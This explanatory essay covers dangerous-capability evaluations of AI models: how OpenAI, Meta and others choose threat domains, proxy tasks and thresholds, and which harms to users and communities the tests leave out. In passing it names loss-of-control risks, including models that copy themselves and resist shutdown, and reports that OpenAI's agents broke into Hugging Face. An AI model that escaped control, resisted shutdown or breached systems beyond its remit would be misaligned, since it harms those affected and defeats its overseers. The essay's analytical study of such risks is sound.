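# What dangerous-capability evaluations cover: predefined threats and the concerns of affected people

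## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation test, and who sets its scope?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would materially help cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, run these tests during training and before release, sometimes with help from government agencies and independent testers. The results help developers decide which safeguards a model needs, or whether to withhold it from release.

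Dangerous-capability evaluations test for a short list of dangers chosen in advance. Critics object that the list leaves out harms that users, workers, patients and communities raise themselves. Defenders answer that a short list makes the tests severe, comparable and usable for release decisions. Much of this disagreement depends on how a test comes to cover some things and leave out others.

### Origins, and what developers track now

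Dangerous-capability evaluation goes back to a proposal in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). Evaluations at that time mostly measured properties like bias, toxicity and truthfulness. The paper proposed adding tests for extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or an upheaval like a war between states. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion, political strategy and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its environment and keep itself running elsewhere.

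Shevlane and colleagues also separated capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries to make it, from propensity, which is how readily it uses a harmful ability. A model that can write working attack code but declines every request for it has the capability without the propensity. Their rule of thumb is that developers should still treat such a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves.

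A proven dangerous capability is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm. It harms somebody only when an attacker uses it against a target whose defences fail. A model with no dangerous capability can also hurt people, and the 2023 proposal set aside two such cases. The first was a model that does an important job incompetently, which existing accuracy tests could catch. The second was "structural" risk, which depends on how a system interacts with social, political and economic forces. Testing the model alone reveals rather little about this risk.

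Developers have since written the tests into safety frameworks, which are published policies on which severe risks a company tests for and what it does with the results. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The frameworks list fewer risk domains (broad classes of harm that a company chooses to track) than the 2023 table. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now handles persuasion, which was on the 2023 list, through its product rules and misuse investigations, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) also has three: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, in which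 humans can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain the ability. These lists can change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The procedure, step by step

Two accounts by practitioners and researchers describe how a worry about one of these domains becomes a test result. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, write as designers of cybersecurity tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, are more interested in what has to be true for the result to mean anything. Put together, their accounts give roughly this sequence:

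1. **Choose a risk domain**, and settle which decision the test will inform.
2. **Write a threat model**, a stated account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps, to whom, and what the AI contributes. A threat scenario makes this concrete with particular kinds of target and a time frame.
3. **Derive the ability** that would make a critical difference to the attacker. It may be a bottleneck, the hardest part of the work, or whatever would let the attack grow in scale.
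4. **Build a proxy task**, a safe stand-in for the dangerous act that evaluators can score.
5. **Elicit the model's best performance.** Evaluators switch off refusals, supply tools and allow repeated attempts, so that a low score reflects inability and not reluctance or clumsy handling.
6. **Compare the score with a capability threshold**, the level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about this level while they design the test and to have nothing left to argue about when the scores arrive.
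7. **Decide** on safeguards, release or further training.

Three steps in this sequence set the evaluation's scope: choosing the domain, choosing the threat scenario, and setting the pass criterion, which is the score at which a result counts as dangerous. Doing the other steps well makes the measurement more accurate but doesn't change what is measured.

A worked example in Gekker and colleagues illustrates how quickly the scope narrows. An official worries that software developers without security training could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. After a few working assumptions, the test covers only developers employed at the infrastructure in question, within one jurisdiction, over the next year. The ability being tested is "lateral movement", which means getting from one machine to another inside a network. Each of these restrictions is sensible, but each also excludes some attackers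 and victims.

Such cuts matter because evaluators may take a low score as reassurance. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the dangerous act requires the skill the task measures and the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm. They think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, with enough expert help, but are much less hopeful about AI systems that act on their own.

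### One cyber scenario, from domain to decision

Meta publishes enough detail to follow one scenario through most of the process. It starts with the domain, and includes a risk in its framework only if the risk meets four criteria. Testers must be able to simulate a causal path to the outcome. The outcome must be catastrophic. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. Finally, its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's own staff apply these criteria after workshops with internal experts and, "where appropriate", external ones. User feedback and incident reports can feed into the process, but risks identified this way must meet the same four criteria.

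Meta's original threat scenario (2025) was the automated, end-to-end compromise of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", with every patch installed and multi-factor login in place. The attacker might seek a ransom or try to steal a company's most valuable secrets. The 2026 version requires only that the target have security typical of its class, but adds that the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In both versions, the AI must make the attack much cheaper or faster. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security, so outsiders cannot check them.

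Meta identifies the abilities the scenario requires, such as planning and carrying out an intrusion without setting off alarms. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To elicit the abilities, the evaluators may retrain the model so that it refuses nothing. They also give it a scaffold (software that lets it use tools over many steps) and ample computing power, and they read the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix.

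The pass criterion has two stages. The first uses simple challenges, each with a single target and minimal defences, and the score is the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the score stays below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the model "moderate or lower" and skips the second stage. This threshold is sensitive because a model that solves a challenge with probability *p* per attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 chance of at least one success in ten, which reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%.

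A model that reaches the initial threshold gets a provisional "high" rating and is then tested on realistic networks of many machines. Completely breaking into a corporate-scale network within ten attempts, without triggering any alert from standard defences, is one result that would confirm the rating. If the rating is confirmed, Meta releases the model only with safeguards that it has shown reduce the risk to moderate. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, and either of them can approve deployment. That is clearer than usual. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found it generally unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

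Numbers like 75% can make the criterion look more settled than it is. In biology, thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to an attacker, and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that developers must judge what these words mean. In cybersecurity, the difficulty is that an advanced skill today may be routine defensive practice later, as the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes.

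The company can also change the scope when it likes. Between February 2025 and April 2026, Meta added loss of control as a domain, rewrote the network scenario, and changed its general standard from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. These changes mostly widened the tests, but the same policy also allows Meta to remove outcomes and scenarios that no longer meet its criteria.

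### Whom the scenario leaves out

Meta's 2025 wording excluded a small clinic with an old server and nobody in charge of security, because the clinic was neither corporate in scale nor well protected. Under the 2026 wording, weak defences no longer exclude the clinic if they are typical of small clinics, but the size of the loss matters. Losing access to patient files for a week would be a serious problem for one clinic, but probably not a catastrophe in Meta's sense. A campaign against thousands of clinics might qualify. Another of Meta's scenarios counts losses to individuals, but only if they come from large-scale fraud.

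A model that can defeat a guarded corporate network can presumably defeat a clinic's too. But failure on the corporate network doesn't show that the clinic is safe, because the model may still be quite good at breaking into a single neglected machine. Meta's simple challenges include roughly that task. A model that succeeds at them moves on to harder tests, and if it fails those, it can be rated "moderate or lower", at which point Meta considers it safe for broad deployment without safeguards specific to these scenarios. The evaluators therefore measure the ability that threatens the clinic, but use it as an early warning of more serious threats.

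This scenario is even further from the situation of a person stalked by a partner. The partner may already know the passwords and have the phone, and so have no need to break into a network or evade an alarm. The victim may lose no money. The "net new" criterion is also an obstacle to covering this harm, because people stalked their partners before general-purpose AI existed. A model that helped the stalker work out the victim's movements from photographs and messages could do grave harm without any of the abilities that this scenario tests.

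OpenAI shares Meta's preference for hard targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI's highest cyber level, "Critical", as covering a model that can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets with little human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet this threshold. Help Net Security reported that the company had by then paused any work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements.

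If a catastrophic harm fails one of the four criteria, for instance because it unfolds gradually, Meta still calls it "serious" but assigns it to other safety and integrity processes. The thresholds and release conditions described above apply only to the catastrophic outcomes on the list.

### Evaluation and assessment

In a footnote to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) distinguish an "evaluation" from an "assessment". An evaluation tends to have structured criteria fixed beforehand, like a standardised exam, while an assessment is open-ended, more like an essay, and its scope emerges during the inquiry. They add that researchers can make either kind comparable across cases, so the two differ in when the scope is settled, not in rigour. The term "evaluation" can apply to tests for everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. Reuel and colleagues study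 bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour, and they deliberately call the tests of these things evaluations.

Few other people follow this usage. Meta, for example, calls its whole testing process a "risk assessment". By the footnote's definition, the capture-the-flag suite is clearly an evaluation. The workshops in which Meta looks for new catastrophic outcomes are closer to an assessment, although the participants are experts and their findings must still meet the four criteria. An inquiry that began by asking clinic staff or stalking victims how AI tools had affected them would be an assessment in the full sense. It could find harms that no scenario mentions, but it would not by itself produce a score to compare with a threshold.

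## Why do developers keep the list of threats short?

Interviews with clinic staff or stalking victims could give a developer dozens of new concerns. A developer that takes all of them seriously may still have good reasons to keep most of them off the list of threats that can stop a release.

### The case for a short list

Manufacturers usually learn from accidents, as when they redesign a brake after the first crashes. Nobody can count on learning that way from an engineered pandemic, because the first failure could kill more people than any later improvement would save. OpenAI similarly says in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* that experience with released models is informative about existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may need safeguards before it has ever happened. A developer that waited for complaints would miss such a harm because it has no victims yet.

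This argument is about the worst outcomes in a domain, but developers can still learn from smaller accidents in the same domain. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company cut its research clusters off from the internet after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

A short list also makes it easier for a company to make binding commitments. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". Meeting such requirements can delay work and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, and estimated that its new monitoring of advanced models used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

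A company will accept the costs of responding to an alarm only if false alarms are rare. Suppose each test on the list wrongly flags 2% of harmless models, independently of the others. With three tests, about 6% of harmless models would set off at least one alarm. With fifty tests, about 64% would, and managers would probably learn to overrule the alarms.

The thresholds are less rigid than this suggests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results internally, makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The company has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A developer can evidently delay a release for reasons broader than a test score.

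Comparing models requires fixed tasks. If the tasks changed with each new concern, evaluators couldn't tell whether a higher score meant a more dangerous model or an easier test. OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model and reserves "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and expert red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm), for cases that need more evidence.

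Writing good tasks also takes scarce expertise. Specialists developed OpenAI's biology tests, which cover five stages from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, aimed to "go deep" in the tracked categories while monitoring other risks more broadly. But the shortage of experts is a better argument against another weapons test than against a test for loneliness, since a psychologist who studies loneliness would not otherwise be writing questions about pathogens. The two tests would compete mainly for money, engineers and management attention.

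The need for secrecy also applies only to some threats. Developers have reason to keep a detailed account of how a novice could make a pathogen within a small group, because it would help a novice do so, but emotional dependence on a chatbot involves no comparable secrets.

Finally, a developer may leave a harm off the list because its other safety work, or someone outside the company, is expected to deal with it. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many less severe harms, and that it set a high bar for its Preparedness Framework so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Persuasion is a disputed case. The framework's first version included a Critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action, but OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level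 of society, and pointed to its support for state legislation on tracing the origin of AI content. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has turned much of this reasoning into a rule. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which the company measures for every covered release, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

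1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm, and frontier AI (the most capable models) enables it.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. *Severe*: a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost, using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
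5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: once the outcome happens, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework's Critical cyber threshold to a model for the first time.

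When OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, it described adding monitoring, security, and alignment (making models behave as intended and respond to human oversight). These additions would extend the company's checks to more stages of a model's development but would not cover new kinds of harm.

OpenAI also has a second tier, "Research Categories", for capabilities that fail at least one criterion but could still contribute to severe harm. It commits to developing threat models and measurements for them. The five current categories include nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, but persuasion is in neither tier.

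### A cyberattack and a chatbot habit

One possible threat is a small criminal group using a model to find unknown flaws in an electricity grid's control systems and shut the grid down. The causal path is easy to state, and evaluators can test whether a model finds and exploits such flaws. A long blackout across a large region could plausibly cause damage on the required scale, and people would feel the effects immediately.

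It takes more argument to show that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid is "net new", because hackers attacked grids before general-purpose AI existed. The difference would be that a small group could do it with few resources. OpenAI reads the criterion in roughly this way, describing the risk at its High cyber threshold as more automation and a greater volume of existing kinds of attack.

It is also plausible that someone who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes a day will come to talk to it for several hours and gradually stop seeing friends. Some users were already attached to companion chatbots in 2021, so this harm can be called new only on the basis of scale and quality. If scale can make a cyberattack "new", it should be able to do the same for dependence on chatbots.

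Harms that affect people one at a time could still meet the severity requirement, because the definition doesn't require the casualties to come from a single event. One person's isolation falls far below the threshold, but if, hypothetically, 100 million people use a chatbot and one in 50,000 of them is gravely injured through dependence on it, that amounts to 2,000 grave injuries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but ties it to a single incident. Dispersed casualties could therefore fit the first definition more easily, even though its threshold is higher.

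Users' dependence on a model is hard to measure. It develops over weeks, and the user's circumstances and product features such as memory and notifications affect it, so a test of the model's best performance won't track it closely. Developers can test for signs of emotional reliance, but those tests measure how a model usually behaves with people rather than what it is capable of.

Dependence also fails the last criterion on the most natural reading. It is gradual, and it can feasibly be remedied, since the company can change the product and many users can cut down. A suicide cannot be undone, and the wording leaves some doubt about whether a remedy has to reverse the injury or only prevent further ones, but the reference to "inevitable" harm suggests the latter. Since a risk has to meet all five criteria, dependence stays off the list.

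OpenAI's decision to track AI self-improvement shows how much judgement goes into choosing which threats to track. A model reaches the High threshold when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer for an assistant. Reaching that threshold doesn't itself hurt anyone, but OpenAI worries that AI progress could then speed up in ways that are hard to track, with consequences that are hard to predict and perhaps impossible to remedy. So the company will track a capability that leads to harm only by a long and indirect path when it thinks the harm may be irreversible.

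### Two harms with the same expected toll

An invented example isolates what the fifth criterion does. Harm A has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a million casualties at once. Harm B causes exactly 100 casualties every year, scattered across the country, and feasible remedies exist. The expected toll is the same:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 casualties a year.

Only harm A passes an "instantaneous" filter. Over fifty years, A has a 0.5% chance of happening, while B causes 5,000 casualties if nobody intervenes. Someone who cares only about expected casualties might find it perverse to test for A and ignore B.

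But the two tolls are equal only if nobody learns how to reduce the harm. If a regulator or the developer finds a fix after three years of B that prevents 90% of later casualties, the fifty-year toll falls from 5,000 to 770. A can't be corrected this way, because there is nothing to observe until the million casualties have occurred. Work done before release is therefore worth more against A, which is the best justification for the filter.

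Another reason to give A extra weight is that a million casualties in one week would overwhelm the hospitals that might have saved some of them, and the damage to government and food supply could cause more. A's probability is also a guess. If it is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, A's expected toll could be as low as 10 or as high as 1,000 a year, while anyone can count B's victims. Many people would want to guard against the upper end of that range. Others would object, with some justification, that a developer could use speculative numbers to put any imagined disaster ahead of a visible one.

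The case for the filter depends on somebody fixing B. Someone has to count the people harmed, which is hard when each case looks like a private misfortune, and someone with the power to change the product has to act. A company that earns money from long conversations may be slow to shorten them. Delay can also make B harder to reverse, since people who have arranged their lives around a product may suffer when it changes. If nobody outside the release process is counting the harm and able to act on it, B will not be fixed if it is left off the list.

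### Harm that accumulates

The example also assumes that A and B are unrelated. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) challenges this kind of separation. An existential risk threatens human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the conventional, "decisive" view, AI would cause one of these outcomes through an abrupt, large-scale event. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

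The mechanism has four stages. A small disturbance occurs, spreads through connected systems, grows through feedback, and eventually pushes the whole system past a tipping point. In one political feedback loop, a government increases AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Kasirzadeh's main illustration is set in 2040, when manipulated media, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs wear down institutions at the same time.

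In the invented example, this would mean that B makes A more likely. If B raises the yearly chance of A from 1 to 2 in 10,000, it adds another 100 expected casualties a year to the 100 it causes directly, so a filter applied to B separately misses half the damage.

Defenders of a short list can reply that the 2040 scenario is a thought experiment and gives no probability of collapse. Kasirzadeh also leaves the setting of critical thresholds to other work, and grants that some social risks have no existential implications. Even if the hypothesis is right, a week of testing a model can't measure the erosion of trust in courts over the next decade. By OpenAI's criteria, such a collapse would be severe and irremediable but probably not measurable. Defenders can conclude that the right response is to monitor society after release.

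Kasirzadeh's comparison with climate change complicates the reply. Each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor, but regulators still test cars before sale because they have decided which small contribution to measure. AI developers could similarly measure, for example, a model's tendency to keep lonely users talking. The accumulative hypothesis gives them a reason to measure such things and to make somebody responsible for adding them up, but it doesn't establish that each one needs a threshold that can stop a release.

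### Ordinary abilities and missing ones

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, thinks the focus on "dangerous capabilities" is a mistake. On this view, exploiting software flaws is less a capability than a dangerous use of ordinary programming skill, and people who defend computer systems use the same skill. Having an ability also doesn't show that a model is likely to use it. Most people could do a good deal of damage but don't, because norms and incentives restrain them. Burden would rather have evaluators identify the circumstances and incentives that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour.

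Shevlane and colleagues had already separated capability from propensity, so the charge that evaluators confuse the two is only partly fair. The comparison with people also works poorly for misuse, because a widely available model serves millions of users and a few with bad intentions may be enough to cause harm. Burden's point is stronger for models that act on their own, because their tendencies matter a great deal. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

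Burden also points out that a system can be dangerous because it lacks a capability. A healthcare AI might give excellent free care to most patients but fail those of a particular race or gender, or work badly under certain conditions. No list of dangerous capabilities would include these failures, because they come from a lack of competence.

The usual answer, as in the 2023 proposal, is that ordinary accuracy tests should catch such failures. There is also a technical reason to keep the tests separate. Testers of dangerous capabilities look for a model's best performance, and may count one success in several attempts as a pass. A model that recommends the right dose nine times out of ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it will also get the dose wrong for one patient in ten. A test for harm to patients has to count failures in the ordinary product, so it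 can't simply be added to the cyber or biology suite.

This answer does not resolve one of Burden's worries, that the label "dangerous" affects what researchers study. If the word comes to mean "on the list", abilities left off the list will get less study, however many people they hurt.

### Selecting what is easy to test

A related complaint is that the "measurable" criterion favours harms that are easy to test. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons supports this complaint. Few harms are more severe, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to the research tier, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The company also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, but it has no nuclear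 or radiological capability threshold that would hold back a release.

Even when a threat is measurable, a test for it can measure the wrong thing. Burden borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of "chmess", a game that differs from chess in a few rules. An observer who saw someone play chmess very well might wrongly conclude that they were good at chess. To avoid this sort of mistake, OpenAI requires tests to "closely track" severe harm, but it largely judges for itself whether they do.

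A threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and defenders of a short list can add that listing an unmeasurable harm would give false comfort. But this is a weaker reason to leave a harm unstudied, because whether a harm can be measured depends partly on past effort. The five-stage biology tests exist because OpenAI had specialists develop them. The research tier is supposed to support the same kind of work on harms that aren't yet measurable, but OpenAI put neither persuasion nor emotional dependence there.

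In May 2026 OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework sets three capability tiers each for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none so far for harmful manipulation. OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing before release.

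## What do published evaluations leave out?

OpenAI's other published tests may still cover a harm that fails its five criteria, or outside researchers may have tested for it. Since 2024, several groups have checked by reading the published documents and counting what they cover.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), all at Google DeepMind, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. They found few tests for anything other than text, and none for several ethical and social risks. Most of the tests covered only the model, not the setting in which people would use it.

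That review catalogued existing tests, but developers may not run all of them, so later studies have looked at what developers report about their own models and what they promise to look for in future ones.

### What developers report at release

Reuel and colleagues reviewed 186 reports that developers published with new models between 2018 and 2025, and 248 sources that appeared after release. These figures come from the paper's version in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The first version, from 2025, had 183 post-release sources. The researchers looked for seven things: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content.

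On most of these dimensions, a report gets 0 if it mentions no evaluation, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 for a benchmark result with little explanation, and 3 if it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context. A company's overall score is the plain average across dimensions and models. Anthropic's nine models average 1.33 on sensitive content, 1.22 on bias, 0.67 on unequal performance, 0.22 on financial cost, 0.11 on privacy and zero on the other two dimensions, which gives the company an overall score of 0.51.

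Very different reports can get the same average score. A report that covers bias thoroughly and nothing else averages 3/7, or about 0.43, and so does a report with one vague sentence on each of three dimensions. A score of 3 doesn't mean that the test was good, because Reuel and colleagues checked only whether developers had reported something, and in how much detail.

Labour is the least covered dimension. In the ICML version, 15 of the developers' 186 reports (8.06%) mention it. The first version put the share at 12.12%. Outsiders can do little to fill this gap because they depend on the developer to disclose how many people labelled its data and in which countries.

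### Developers compared with outsiders

The study's main comparison is between first-party evaluations, done by the model's developer, and third-party evaluations, done by someone independent of the developer. In the ICML version, first-party reports average 0.77 for detail and third-party reports average 2.64. The averages in the first version were 0.72 and 2.62, so the gap hardly changed as the sample grew.

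Part of that contrast comes from how the averages are calculated. A developer's report gets a zero for every dimension it skips, but third-party sources evidently don't. Hardly any of them covers labour, and a source with full marks on the other six dimensions and a zero for labour would average 18/7, or about 2.57, which is below the third-party average of 2.64. The researchers also found most outside work by searching for each dimension by name, and kept only peer-reviewed papers from those searches. A paper on bias is therefore scored on its treatment of bias and isn't marked down for ignoring carbon emissions.

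So the comparison is between specialists writing on their own subject and developers writing about everything at once. It is good evidence that careful tests of bias and hateful content are possible, and that developers rarely publish any. But it doesn't show that a typical outside evaluator covers more topics than a typical developer. A regression did find the gap within all seven dimensions, though the researchers warn that the estimate for labour is weak.

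The first-party figure of 0.77 may also overstate the scores of reports released with a model. The study's quarterly averages for the 186 release reports give an overall average of about 0.56. The 0.77 figure probably includes reports that developers published later, since 17 of the 248 post-release sources are entirely by developers and another 20 combine a developer's results for its own model with results for other companies' models.

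Third-party evaluators also leave topics out. For Anthropic's models, Reuel and colleagues counted 101 third-party evaluations of sensitive content, 6 of privacy, and none of environmental cost or labour. Third parties also concentrate on well-known American and Chinese models. People who rely on a less popular model, perhaps because it handles their language better, may find that nobody has tested it on any of these topics.

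### Why developers report less than they used to

Developers report less on some dimensions than they used to. The average score for environmental cost was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. The quarterly averages fluctuate because they cover few models, four in the earliest quarter and eleven in the latest. The mix of companies also changed, and a new company that reports nothing can lower the average even if the others' reporting hasn't changed.

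Comparing a company's releases over time avoids that problem. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

In September 2025, researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit groups that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down in the current political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

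Reputation also helps explain why sensitive content gets the most attention. Business customers worry that a chatbot will embarrass them, so corporate risk management already covers toxic output. Bias and unequal performance are less likely to embarrass anyone. For example, a model that works slightly worse for one group of patients may never produce an answer that looks scandalous.

Some of the interviewees' explanations were more innocent. Developers lack reliable methods for evaluating privacy and labour, and some lack the staff. One interviewee said that certain providers of computing power won't even disclose a data centre's postcode, which makes its environmental impact hard to estimate. These difficulties are real, but they don't explain a decline in reporting, because developers had already published environmental figures for earlier models and many could presumably have continued.

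There were only ten interviews, and the researchers say that smaller organisations and countries outside Europe and North America were poorly represented. Still, the interviewees had little reason to invent unflattering motives for their own industry. One also wanted "mechanisms that allow nontechnical stakeholders to translate their experiences" into evaluations, which suggests that some developers see the lack of outside voices as a problem too.

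The study can't show whether developers neglect these harms because they are busy testing for weapons and cyberattacks. Answering that would require scores for both kinds of testing. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, but left them out of the dataset because they concern domains such as biosecurity.

A zero may mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test but didn't publish the result. EvalEval, the research coalition the study belongs to, warns in a guide to its evaluation cards that the absence of a result is not evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of harm either. Even published results may be hard to interpret, since only about 3% of the scores in EvalEval's collection come with complete documentation of the set-up, according to the guide.

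### What safety frameworks promise to look for

Release reports describe what a developer did with one model, whereas safety frameworks set out what it plans to do with later ones. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving firm commitments more credit than phrases like "we may consider". They then used weighted averages to score each framework in four areas, which count equally towards its total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, which is the average of its scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49% in those areas, and the median total was 18%.

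Much of that total doesn't depend on which harms a company considers. Anthropic's best area was governance, where it earned credit for measures such as having an executive responsible for the policy. A company could raise its score a great deal by improving its audits while still testing for the same threats.

The criterion most relevant to scope is whether a company has a process for discovering kinds of risk it hasn't yet identified, such as open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for failures without a fixed target. All twelve companies scored 0 or 10%. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the frameworks describes an explicit effort to find new categories of risk.

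This result looks less bad next to the rest of the study, which shows that some developers do have a process for finding new risks. On a separate criterion, for finding new risk domains after release, Meta and Cohere scored 50%, though Cohere's process is mostly about security vulnerabilities. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on that criterion, so there is still not much searching. Meta also scored 75% for its plans to bring newly found risks into its risk models, and its expert workshops count toward that score.

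Nine of the twelve frameworks track two to four domains. The usual ones are cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Stelling and colleagues treat these four as the suggested set and identify Google DeepMind as the only company that covers them all. A framework could cover all four without mentioning discrimination, working conditions or emotional dependence. It could also get credit for covering cyber offence even if its scenarios leave out small clinics.

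Most companies don't explain why a domain is absent. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for the reasons they gave. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for inclusion, but don't show which criterion each excluded category fails. Cohere says it rejects radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because the research on them is methodologically immature. It still scored 10% or less, so the scores evidently involve a fair amount of judgement. The researchers acknowledge this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores.

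The researchers also read only the frameworks, which don't cover all of a company's testing. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but the researchers weren't sure they should credit a practice that its framework didn't mention, because the company might have dropped it. That seems fair if the aim is to find out what a company has committed to do, but frameworks are a poor guide to its recent testing and can understate or overstate it. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third of the twelve, so that score needs some caution.

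### Have later frameworks changed this?

The scores describe Anthropic's policy from May 2025, because the scoring ended before the company published a new version in February 2026. Meta also added loss of control after the scoring ended. The best overview of more recent changes is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It grades nine AI companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026.

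According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller frameworks. It highlights more detailed threat modelling at Meta, where it also mentions loss of control, and coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models in internal use at Google DeepMind. These improvements make the tests more complete, but within the familiar set of severe risks. The main change it reports in Anthropic's new policy is a weaker commitment to pause development, which affects how the company responds to dangers, not which ones it tests for.

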